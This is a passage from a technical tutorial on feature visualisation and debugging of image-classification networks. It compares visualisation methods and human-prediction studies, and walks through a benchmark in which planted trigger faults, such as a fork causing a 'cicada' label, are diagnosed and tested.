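| Dependence on a learned prior | None in the basic method | High | None with L2; high with a strong discriminator | High |
| Cost | Low | Moderate to high | Each step is cheap, but a run may need very many | Moderate to high; later pictures in an inverse set are cheap |
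| Typical false impression | A rare texture is the neuron's main role | The neuron needs the whole object | The mode where the chain got stuck is the only one | The neuron ignores whatever the model can't draw |

No column is best for every neuron. The first column is often enough for a neuron in an early layer. For a later neuron, it is useful to combine a direct search with a sampler because they tend to fail in different ways. Two methods that use the same generator give much weaker confirmation, since both will miss whatever the generator can't produce.

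### When sampling finds a second mode

Suppose the generator's best picture is a dog face, but a sampler with a better image model also returns clocks. The neuron may respond to clocks, or the image model may have added them to pictures that excite the neuron for another reason. Measuring the activation on 50 clock photographs and 50 similar photographs without clocks can distinguish these explanations. For the invented neuron, the average activation is 4 with clocks and 0 without, so the neuron does respond to clocks.

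This can explain an error that the dog picture alone would not. For example, the network might label a wall clock as a dog. If the neuron's weight to the dog class is 0.5, a dog's face adds 3 to the dog score through this neuron, and the clock adds 2, or two-thirds as much. Whether this is enough to cause the error depends on the other neurons.

Dogs and clocks might be separate modes or two examples of a broader pattern, such as a round outline with marks inside. Testing the neuron on plates, buttons and wheels would help distinguish these possibilities. The invented neuron gives all of these objects an activation of 0, since they fall under "everything else", so a round outline isn't enough to activate it. In a real neuron, high activations on a series of shapes between a dog's face and a clock would suggest that it responds to one broad pattern instead.

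### When a sampler is stuck in one mode

A second sampler might return only dog faces. The activation would stay at 6, every picture would look realistic, and the result would agree with both the generator and the top nine photographs. But none of the three would show the human faces and clocks that account for most of the neuron's activation on natural images.

To move from dogs to clocks, a chain may have to pass through images with an activation of 0. If only the activation affected this move, the typical waiting time would grow roughly in proportion to exp(6β), which is about 400 at β = 1 and 163,000 at β = 2. Increasing β to get images with higher activations can therefore trap the chain more firmly, even though at β = 2 the ideal sampler would spend most of its time on the texture.

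If photographs of clocks excite the neuron but clocks never appear in the samples, starting a chain from one of those photographs helps show whether the sampler was stuck. Reconstructing the photograph helps show whether the generator can produce what excites the neuron, and if it can't, longer runs won't help.

### A table for reading disagreements

The same reasoning applies to other combinations of results. The last column gives the next measurement to make, which usually takes less work than running another visualisation method.

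| What differs | Rival explanations | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct maximisation shows a texture; the generator shows a dog face | The generator can't draw the texture, or its search failed | Reconstruct the texture with the generator and compare activations |
| Direct maximisation shows a texture; the top photographs show dog faces | The texture is rare in photographs, or it occurs only in synthetic images | Search a larger collection for the texture and measure cropped examples |
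| The top photographs show dog faces; the sampler shows mostly human faces | Human faces are weaker but more common, or the sampler adds them regardless of the neuron | Measure random photographs of both; repeat the sampling with β = 0 |
| One sampler shows clocks; the generator's best picture doesn't | Clocks are a weaker mode, or the sampler's image model added them | Compare activations on photographs with and without clocks |
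| Photographs of clocks excite the neuron; the sampler never shows clocks | The chain is stuck, the image model can't draw clocks, or something else in the photographs excites the neuron | Cover the clocks in the photographs; then start a chain from one and test its reconstruction |
| The sampler shows faces at one setting and texture at another | The balance between frequency and activation has changed, or a chain has moved between modes without covering them all | Repeat both settings from several starts and record every activation |
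| Ordinary searches give one picture; a diverse batch gives many | The neuron tolerates the differences, or the term for variety created them | Measure each picture separately and repeat with a weaker variety term |
| Nothing differs: every method shows dog faces | Dogs are the only mode, or every method favours strong, natural-looking images | Measure random photographs from lower activation bands |

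## Testing whether a picture is true of the network

If a synthetic picture shows a jet of water, the neuron may respond to jets of water, but this is only a guess until we measure the neuron on images that weren't used to make the picture. To test the guess, we write down what we think the neuron responds to and predict its activation on new images before measuring it. The prediction has to come first because someone who has already seen the measurements can nearly always find a description that fits them.

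The description also has to be specific enough for a test to show that it is wrong. "The neuron has something to do with water" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. A better description is "A visible jet of water raises the activation above 8, on a boat or anywhere else", which could easily fail. The threshold should come from the neuron's activations on ordinary photographs, for example the level that only 1% of them exceed.

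### A worked test

Suppose the synthetic pictures for a neuron like neuron C in the earlier fireboat example show white jets of water, and only 1% of ordinary photographs give the neuron an activation above 8. We collect 40 new photographs of fireboats with their hoses on and edit each one in two ways. One edit removes the jets and fills the gap with matching background. The other keeps the jets and repaints an equally large piece of background, which shows how much editing alone affects the neuron. We also paste jets into photographs of lifeboats, and collect photographs of fountains and white smoke.

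| Images | Prediction | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fireboats with jets | Above 8 | 12.1 |
| Same photographs, jets removed | Below 8 | 3.0 |
| Same photographs, background repainted | Above 8 | 11.6 |
| Lifeboats without jets | Below 8 | 2.4 |
| Same photographs, jets added | Above 8 | 10.9 |
| Fountains | Above 8 | 11.2 |
| Plumes of white smoke | Below 8 | 9.8 |

The fairest measure of the jets' effect is the difference between the two edited versions of each photograph, since both have been through the editor. The average difference is 11.6 − 3.0 = 8.6. If these differences have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 4/√40, or about 0.63, and the 95% confidence interval is about 7.3 to 9.9. The jets clearly matter, and the fountains show that the boat is unnecessary.

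But the result for smoke contradicts the claim, and the neuron may instead respond to any white plume against a darker background. This new description fits every row of the table, but we wrote it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new images, such as steam from a kettle and jets of muddy water.

A description can also be correct but incomplete. To check this, we take 100 random photographs that activate the neuron above 8 and count how many fit the description. If 60 show white plumes and 40 show lace curtains, the plume description covers only 60% of the strong responses. We would miss the curtains if we only tested images chosen to match the description.

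### Photographs helped people more than synthetic pictures

We can test how useful a picture is to people in a similar way. If the picture shows them what a neuron responds to, they should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to new images.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tried this with internal channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, and chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or end-to-end pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

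In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance (50%). They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic pictures, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs in the same set-up. When they saw just one strongly activating image, their scores fell to 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than other people. Channels whose synthetic pictures looked especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones.

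One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, which is a good reason to look at photographs first. But the experiment doesn't show that participants understood what caused the activation. If the reference photographs all show dogs and only one of the new photographs does, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to the fur, the eyes or the grass.

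### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made this shortcut harder with the covering task later used for MACO and VITAL. They took two copies of a photograph and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels on a side. They placed the square where it lowered the channel's activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other.

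The researchers compared five conditions, with 50 online participants in each:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Nine top photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, but none was significantly better than the others. Even the blurred photographs, which showed the part that mattered, gave no extra benefit. Two simple rules did nearly as well without any reference images. Choosing the copy whose main object was less covered and choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area each gave 63%.

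These results are evidence against the claim that synthetic pictures isolate causes better than photographs do. The pictures may still be useful, because channels differed widely around the average. Participants also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. A fixed square is also imprecise, since it may cover only part of the important pattern or several patterns at once.

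Accuracy in this kind of task depends heavily on the choice of neurons and images. In a similar test by Görgün and colleagues, participants scored 87% with the older Fourier pictures, 20 points more than Zimmermann and colleagues' participants scored with pictures made by the same general method. We should therefore compare visualisation methods only within a single study.

All these prediction experiments used end-to-end pictures, and neither Fel and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues included a GAN-based or sampling-based method. Photographs' lead over end-to-end pictures may not extend to those methods, whose pictures are usually more realistic or more varied.

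### How participants can succeed by elimination

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to nine networks. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann's team tested 80 neurons or channels per network and concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants chose correctly 83% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

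Colin and colleagues argue that people can do well on this task without understanding the neuron. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer. To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about what activates the neuron, so participants should have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

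The shortcut therefore helps more with some networks than with others. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's score in this control from its original score, which puts the transformer ahead, by 27 points to 23. But the order depends on the correction. We could instead divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

(original score − control score) / (100 − control score)

This gives 23/40 (57.5%) for the ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 (56.9%) for the transformer. The control experiment is good evidence against the old ranking, but only weak evidence for the reverse ranking.

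The shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of photographs in the study by Borowski and colleagues. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they had no weakly activating images to help them eliminate an answer, and they still did better with photographs, by 73% to 64%.

### Clicking on the feature instead

Colin and colleagues' own clicking task avoids the choice between two images. They took the correct regions from a heatmap made by covering many random parts of the image and recording the feature's response. If p is the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and m is the share with values below the heatmap's average, the score for a click above the average is

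50 + 50 · (p − m) / (1 − m)

A click below the average scores 50 · p/m, where p is the share of all pixels it ranks above and m is the share that are below average. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click that ranks above 91% of all pixels scores 50 + 50 · 0.21/0.3, or 85.

Completely random clicks score 75 − 50m on average, or 40 in this example. Colin and colleagues instead treat 50, the score for a click on a pixel of average value, as chance. The more a feature concentrates on a small area, the higher m tends to be, and the lower the average score for random clicks. So this scale doesn't give every network the same baseline either.

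This bias makes one of their findings more convincing. Networks whose features were active in small areas got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91, even though random clicking would score worse on such features. The scores had no significant correlation with the networks' performance on standard vision tasks, but a test on six networks could have detected only a very strong relationship.

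The scores also depend on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, the larger of the two networks trained on labelled photographs still ranked first, but its score fell from 86 to 74. The smaller one's score fell from 80 to 69, putting it behind two of the newer general-purpose networks. The evidence therefore supports the comparison between networks of similar size better than a general claim that training on labels gives clearer features.

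Participants saw a MACO picture alongside the photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell how much the picture contributed. A useful variation for debugging would remove one of the three at a time and measure how much the scores fall.

### Checking how the network processes the picture

A picture can make sense to people even if the network processes it quite differently from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues test for this by comparing the activations that synthetic pictures and photographs produce throughout the network. If a synthetic picture shows what a "cat" neuron responds to in real cats, it should activate many of the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats do.

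They used GoogLeNet, ten random ImageNet classes and ten synthetic pictures per class, made with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from two images. This is high when the neurons that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. They made three kinds of comparison: photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and synthetic pictures with photographs of their class. Then they put every layer on the same scale:

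similarity = (S_picture − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

Each S is an average correlation. If, in some layer, the average correlation is 0.40 between two photographs of cats, 0.20 between a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane, and 0.25 between a synthetic cat and a photographed one, the similarity is (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20), or 0.25. A similarity of 1 means the synthetic picture is as close to the photographs as they are to one another, and 0 means it is no closer than a photograph of something else.

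In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat produced activations no more like those of a photographed cat than a photographed pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third, partly because the search had optimised the pictures to activate an output neuron. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Ordinary unfamiliarity can't explain why the network processes synthetic pictures differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the photograph comparisons with newly collected photographs of ImageNet's classes, which differ from the training images, and with photographs of objects outside those classes, which differ much more. In most layers, the network still processed photographs of the same kind of object much more similarly than it processed synthetic pictures and photographs. However, the synthetic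 pictures may be much more unusual than either collection, which could still account for the difference.

Layout may also contribute to the difference, because the comparison includes every position in a layer. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, whereas these pictures often repeat fragments all over the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

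The experiment covers one method, one network and ten output neurons, so other pictures could do better. VITAL would probably score higher because it adjusts its pictures to match activations from photographs, but for the same reason a high score would be weaker evidence in its favour. A realistic generated picture could score well and still be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to grass but whose synthetic picture shows cows on grass. The network may process this picture just like a photograph of cows, so the check would not reveal that the cows are irrelevant.

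Internal neurons have no class, so we need to adapt the check. We can replace the same-class photographs with ones that strongly activate the neuron, replace the photographs from other classes with random ones, and use only the layers before the neuron. If the neuron has several modes, we should compare the picture with photographs from the mode the picture seems to show. Low similarity is a reason to rely more on photographs, but even if similarity is high, we still need to run the tests with edited images.

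### What the strongest image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what we can learn from maximisation, even when it works perfectly. Suppose we know that a neuron's highest activation is 10 and its lowest is 0, and we know exactly which images produce them. If we guess 5 for any other image, we will be wrong by at most 5. They show that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error.

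Two neurons can share the same weakest and strongest images but respond differently to the images between them. For example, a row of images might change gradually from the weakest at position 0 to the strongest at position 1. One neuron's activation stays at 0 until position 0.5, then rises steadily to 10. The other's rises steadily to 10 by position 0.5, then stays there. At position 0.5, one activation is 0 and the other is 10, so any single prediction based on the two extreme images is wrong by at least 5 for one of the neurons. We can't tell from those images whether the activation at position 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

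Knowing how fast the neuron's activation can change along the row can help. If it changes by at most 12 per row length, the activation at position 0.5 must be between 4 and 6. If the limit is 20, it could be anything from 0 to 10. For a real network, we rarely know a limit tight enough to be useful.

If pixel values have limits, the images that activate a neuron most and least may not identify it, even if it is linear. For example, with two pixels whose values range from 0 to 1, the neurons f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their highest activation when both pixels are white and their lowest when both are black. But if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. An L2 penalty strong enough to keep the pixels within their limits removes the ambiguity, because the best image is then proportional to the weights. This works only because we already know that the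 neuron is linear.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often pictures mislead in practice. It doesn't contradict the study by Borowski and colleagues, in which participants did better than chance. Neurons in trained networks may usually behave more predictably than the examples in the proof, but Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which ones do.

They also looked for signs that simpler neurons are easier to understand. For each of 84 GoogLeNet neurons, they started from photographs that activated it strongly and maximised the activation further. People tended to find a neuron easier to interpret when the gradient kept almost the same direction over the first few steps (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.36). But the straightness of the whole search path showed no relationship with interpretability, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

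The same argument applies to the photographs that activate a neuron most, and to any limited set of samples. Each measured image gives the activation at one point, and we have to assume how the neuron behaves between those points. Tests on new images don't remove the need for this assumption, but they do check it on images we care about.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network and forming ideas about it, preferably alongside photographs, but not for confirming those ideas. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

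### Automating the tests

Testing thousands of neurons by hand would take too long. In 2024, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA, an AI agent that chooses and combines software tools to run repeated experiments on a vision network's neurons. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a fixed procedure called SIEVE instead:

1. Run the network on a collection of photographs. For each neuron, divide the activation that only 1% of photographs exceed by the median activation, and set the neuron aside if the result is below 10.
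2. Take the neuron's 20 top photographs and crop each to the region where the neuron is most active.
3. Group similar crops, so that a neuron with several modes can have several descriptions.
4. Use CLIP to compare each group with a fixed list of concepts, and keep the two that match best.
5. Give each concept to a text-to-image diffusion model, which generates a set of new images.
6. Measure the neuron's activation on these images and discard concepts that rarely activate it.

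Step 6 uses a score called the activation rate:

activation rate = (generated images with activation above T) / (all generated images)

T is the activation that only 1% of the original photographs exceed. For neuron 162 in the last internal layer of a ResNet-18, the top photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for images generated from the first phrase and 98% for images generated from the second, so SIEVE kept only "curly dense coat".

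The discarded phrase may not be completely wrong. If the generated images behaved like random photographs, only about 1% would exceed T. A rate of 26% suggests that pictures of small round beards often contain something the neuron responds to, perhaps curly hair. A high rate is ambiguous too, because a picture of a curly coat will probably include the rest of the dog, and the neuron could be responding to either. To test which, we could generate pairs of dogs from the same random noise, one with a curly coat and one with a smooth coat, and check that little else had changed, as in the fireboat test.

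Ji and colleagues compared SIEVE with several earlier methods for describing neurons in the last internal layer of a ResNet-50. SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, which also matches photographs with a list of words. Without step 6, SIEVE reached 73%.

These figures exaggerate the improvement. SIEVE calculates the average activation rate, removes every description below it, and averages the rest. Suppose four descriptions have rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. Their average is 55%, so SIEVE removes the last two and the average rises to 85%, even though the remaining descriptions are no more accurate than before. Removing bad descriptions is useful, but it raises the average automatically, and Ji and colleagues don't report applying the same filter to the earlier methods. The 73% is a fairer figure to compare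 with 58%, although SIEVE has also excluded neurons without a clear preference by that stage.

The rate also depends on the image generator. SIEVE's average rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images looked quite different from real aerial views, so a low rate could mean that the description was wrong or that the generator rendered it poorly. Testing the network on real photographs that match the description would help distinguish these explanations.

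SIEVE's fixed list of concepts, which contained about 3,000 common words in the main comparison, also limits it. Like prompt-based methods, SIEVE has difficulty with patterns that are hard to name. For neurons that respond to such patterns, a person can look at synthetic pictures and write the description, and software can still measure the responses.

Anyone using SIEVE to choose neurons for debugging should retest the surviving descriptions on newly generated images. Some descriptions will have passed step 6 partly by luck, and their rates will probably fall on the second test. Recording how many neurons end up with no description is also useful, since the neuron causing an error may be one of them.

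## A debugging workflow and the evidence for it

The most direct way to test whether visualisations help with debugging is to show people visualisations from a network with a known fault and ask them what causes it. Casper, Li and colleagues did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), using a ResNet-50 with 12 planted faults, each of which made the network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appeared in the image. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji; four were styles applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin; and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. The patches and styles produced the wrong label in 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects in 31% to 43%.

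For each fault, the researchers made 100 pictures with each of nine methods and kept the ten with the best optimisation scores. A separate group of 100 people then judged each method's pictures, choosing each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

### What people could recognise

Four of the nine methods use activation maximisation with either Fourier parameterisation or a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small untrained network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. With a CPPN, the search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. The researchers applied both versions to the output neuron for the wrong class and to ten internal neurons associated with that class.

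The other five methods look for something that changes the network's answer when added to a photograph. TABOR and adversarial patches optimise pixels. The two robust feature-level adversary (RFLA) methods use a trained image generator. RFLA-Perturb adjusts values inside the generator, and RFLA-Gen retrains it to produce many different patches. SNAFUE takes generated patches and searches 265,457 natural images for ones that produce similar activations in the last internal layer.

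The table gives Casper and colleagues' results as percentages of correct answers. The patch, style and object columns each average the results for four faults.

| Method | All 12 faults | Patches | Styles | Objects | Fork only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, internal neurons | 12 | 11 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| CPPN, internal neurons | 24 | 29 | 10 | 33 | 39 |
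| CPPN, output neuron | 37 | 62 | 6 | 45 | 83 |
| TABOR | 18 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial patch | 30 | 48 | 18 | 25 | 90 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 47 | 51 | 12 | 80 | 98 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 42 | 13 | 71 | 1 |
| SNAFUE | 39 | 29 | 10 | 77 | 71 |
| All nine together | 49 | 58 | 8 | 81 | 88 |

Even with the best methods, people scored below 50% on average, and no method worked for styles. TABOR scored highest on styles, but its pictures looked like noise. The researchers suspect the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the other seven. On any one fault, two methods' scores need to differ by about 14 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance.

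Adversarial patches and RFLA-Perturb offer the closest comparison between a pixel-based method and a generator-based one, since both search for a patch that changes the label of other photographs. They did about equally well on patch triggers. On the apple, sandwich and doughnut triggers, adversarial patches scored 1%, 3% and 6%, while RFLA-Perturb scored 61%, 99% and 61%. Much of the difference is probably because a generator trained on photographs can produce everyday objects, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

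Showing people the pictures from all nine methods raised the average by only about one point over RFLA-Perturb, which is not statistically significant. If we take the best method for each fault, the average is 72%. This overstates what anyone could achieve, because we choose each method after seeing the scores. But it suggests that the methods find different faults, and that people struggle to pick out the useful pictures when they see them all at once. In practice, we can measure each picture's effect on the network and discard those with little effect before anyone interprets them.

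### Why internal neurons did badly

For the CPPN, pictures of internal neurons scored 24%, compared with 37% for the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across several neurons, and that visualising ten neurons brings in features unrelated to the fault. Some of the internal pictures were also plain grey because the software had failed to produce anything.

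The way they chose the neurons may matter more. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in the last internal layer, and chose the ten that raised the target class's score most on average. This favours neurons that are often active. Suppose neuron A has a weight of 0.5 to the cicada class and an activation of 1 on every photograph. Neuron B has a weight of 1 to the same class and an activation of 4, but only on the one photograph in a thousand that contains a fork. Doubling A raises the cicada score by 0.5 on average, while doubling B raises it by only 0.004. But on a photograph with a fork, B contributes 4 to the cicada score and A only 0.5.

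The result is therefore a good reason not to choose internal neurons by their average effect on ordinary photographs. It provides little evidence about neurons chosen using images on which the network fails, which the researchers assumed the user did not have.

### Saliency tools, caveats and missing methods

Saliency tools mark the parts of an existing image that affected the network's output. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on images containing a patch trigger, and measured how closely each tool's map matched the patch's true position. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently on both networks they tested. Occlusion can still miss small features, large features and combinations of features.

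CLIP was also tried as a replacement for the human judges, but its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21% for any method.

The researchers warn that their results may depend on the 12 faults and on the design of the survey. A planted fault creates an unusually strong link between trigger and label, so real faults may be harder to find. Multiple choice makes the task easier than real debugging, where nobody provides a list containing the right answer. The researchers also did not compare the synthetic pictures with photographs that strongly activated the same neurons, so the scores aren't evidence that synthesis is the better place to start.

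None of the nine methods was a sampler of the kinds described earlier. The comparison did not include LDAM, PPGN or the inverse-set method, and EnergyDPS did not yet exist. RFLA-Gen comes closest because it learns a distribution of patches, but it is designed to change a label rather than to cover the images that excite a neuron. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence for or against sampling. Running a sampler on the same 12 faults would be a useful experiment.

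### The 2024 competition

The same team then invited others to beat the 49% score and to find four more faults whose triggers it kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that RFLA-Gen2, a modified RFLA-Gen, set a new record, but style faults remained hard to find.

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Contestants could use any method, so these results reflect their judgement as well as their tools.

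The two entries that found all four, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, both compared the faulty network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs uses words rather than pictures. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's activations, then calculates how strongly a class score responds to a small move in that direction. Words that affect the faulty network much more than the ordinary one are likely to be related to the fault. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison explains their success, but anyone who has kept an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) can easily try it.

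Another entry, Prototype Generation, optimised the pixels directly and included a term for variety. It found that maximising the class score tended to obscure the trigger with the ordinary features of the class. Changing the objective did not completely remove the problem.

### The order of the steps

Nobody appears to have tested the workflow below as a whole, although there is evidence for several of its steps. The faster steps come first because they may make the slower ones unnecessary. The running times are only a rough guide, since they come from the studies described earlier and from Ju and colleagues, and were measured on different graphics cards.

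The last column follows the benchmark's fork fault, which made the network label photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

| Step | What ends the step or the search | Cost | Fork fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the failure | Stop if wrong labels or badly prepared images explain the errors | A person's time | Known in advance |
| 2. List the neurons | If no neuron recurs, split the failures into groups and start again | A short calculation per failing image | Illustrative; the researchers chose neurons differently |
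| 3. Look at photographs | If covering a shared object corrects the label, go to step 7 | About 71 minutes for all of ImageNet, shared among all the neurons | Illustrative |
| 4. Optimise pixels from several starts | If a picture suggests a specific cause, go to step 7 | About 12 to 48 seconds per picture | Run for both internal and output neurons |
| 5. Add a generator | If a picture suggests a specific cause, go to step 7 | From about 4 minutes per picture with DiffExplainer to 10 minutes per prompt with DEXTER | Run for the output class only |
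| 6. Sample | Skip this if no result could change the repair | About 22 minutes for 14 EnergyDPS pictures | Illustrative |
| 7. Test the explanation | If the prediction fails, return to step 3 | Mostly the time needed to edit photographs | Illustrative |
| 8. Repair | Stop without a repair if the association is legitimate | Retraining one layer | Illustrative |
| 9. Re-test | Finish if the errors fall and nothing else gets worse | One pass through the test images | Illustrative |

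### From the failure to the photographs

To debug a network, we need to describe its failure specifically enough to count cases, as in "it labels photographs of place settings as cicadas" rather than "it is bad at tableware". The fork trigger worked in 30.8% of test images, so we would expect about 62 of 200 photographs with forks to get the label "cicada".

Using both groups to list neurons helps rule out false suspects, because we can compare each neuron's contributions between them. We should set aside half of each group before looking at any pictures, so that we can re-test on images that have not influenced the diagnosis.

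To look for a shared cause in natural images, we can sort all the photographs that do not show cicadas by their cicada score. If forks keep appearing near the top, we cover the forks and run the network again. If the label changes to the right one, we don't need synthetic pictures at this point and can go straight to a more careful test.

The search can miss a trigger even when the collection contains it. In one check, Casper and colleagues added the four trigger patches to the images that SNAFUE could search, and the actual patch appeared among its ten best results for only two of the four faults. So if the sorted photographs show no clear pattern, it is reasonable to move on to synthetic pictures, even when the collection is large.

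### Optimised and generated pictures of the fork

The researchers ran pixel optimisation for the fork fault. With the output neuron, 83% of people recognised the fork in CPPN pictures and 10% in Fourier pictures. With internal neurons, the scores were 39% and 6%. One failed attempt is therefore a poor reason to give up on pixel optimisation, and changing how the method represents the image may help more than running it for longer.

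Several starts help only if we keep the different results. Suppose 90 of 100 runs produce cicada wings with an activation of 20, and ten produce forks with an activation of 15. Keeping the ten highest activations would discard every fork. Grouping similar pictures and keeping the strongest one from each group works better. If one start in ten leads to a fork, ten starts have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and 29 starts have a 95% chance. At 48 seconds each, 29 starts take about 23 minutes.

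The fork gave both the best and the worst results for the generator step. RFLA-Perturb scored 98%, but RFLA-Gen scored 1%, even though it worked well for the other three objects. Guessing would give 12.5%, so RFLA-Gen's pictures must have led people to a wrong answer. So a clear generated picture can be misleading, and the lack of one doesn't rule out a fault.

The competition entry FEUD combined the two approaches. It optimised a patch, described it with CLIP and then used a diffusion model to make it more realistic. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the fork correctly mentions a fork on a plate, but the caption for the apple describes somebody holding a blue and green object.

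Text can also introduce errors. Ju and colleagues use CLIP to make neuron visualisations easier to recognise. The description of one ImageNet class is "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", and some of the pictures made with it included Donald Trump's face. As with a class term, it is worth comparing pictures made with and without the text.

These generator-based results all concern output classes. The benchmark did not test whether people would still recognise the fork in generated pictures of an internal neuron such as B.

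### When sampling can change the decision

Suppose neuron B is active on every photograph of a fork, and we are considering weakening its link to the cicada class. This should do little harm if B responds only to forks, but it could make the network worse at recognising real cicadas if B also responds to cicada wings. Sampling is worthwhile here because the result would affect the repair. Sampling would be less useful if we were going to correct the training labels and retrain the whole network anyway.

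Sampling is most clearly justified when a neuron seems to have several modes, perhaps because the photographs that activate it fall into separate groups or different starting points produce unrelated pictures. PPGN's varied samples for a face neuron are some evidence that sampling helps, but no study has measured whether people diagnose faults more accurately with samples than with single pictures.

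Sampling is also useful when the error occurs at an ordinary activation level. If B's activation is about 4 on the failing images, we can sample images that give it an activation between 3 and 5. The evidence comes mainly from the face neuron that Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán sampled at two levels, but the argument applies to any neuron whose response changes with activation.

A third case is comparing two checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues compared networks with and without parameter averaging, but this is weak evidence because of the problems described earlier. The competition gives some support for comparing networks but not for using samples to do it, so the case for sampling here rests mostly on argument.

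We can make the comparison less dependent on judgement by measuring each checkpoint's samples in both checkpoints. First, we divide each activation by the level that only 1% of photographs exceed in that checkpoint, so that the scales match. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Images sampled from | Activation in the old checkpoint | Activation in the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 1.5 | 1.4 |
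| New checkpoint | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The neuron in the later checkpoint still responds to the old patterns but now responds to new ones too. This comparison makes sense only if one checkpoint was trained from the other, because the same neuron may have different roles in two networks trained separately. Samples may also contain fine detail that activates the neuron only in the checkpoint used to generate them, so we should confirm the difference with photographs.

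The last case is a network still in training. Jiang and colleagues recommend LDAM partly for such networks, citing earlier work suggesting that people understand a model better when they can adjust it directly, particularly during training. But they did not test whether LDAM helped anyone find a training fault. L2-penalised pixel optimisation takes less computation, so sampling during training makes sense mainly when we need to see the variety of responses.

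### Testing the fork explanation

The benchmark reports the share of test images in which the fork trigger produced the wrong label, but not the results of the edits and measurements that would test a diagnosis. The following numbers are invented to show what those results might look like.

The network labels 31 of 100 new photographs containing forks as cicadas. We predict that removing the forks will correct most of these errors. After we remove them, only one photograph is still labelled a cicada. When we instead leave the forks in place and repaint an equally large area elsewhere, 30 are still labelled cicadas. This is strong evidence that the forks cause the errors.

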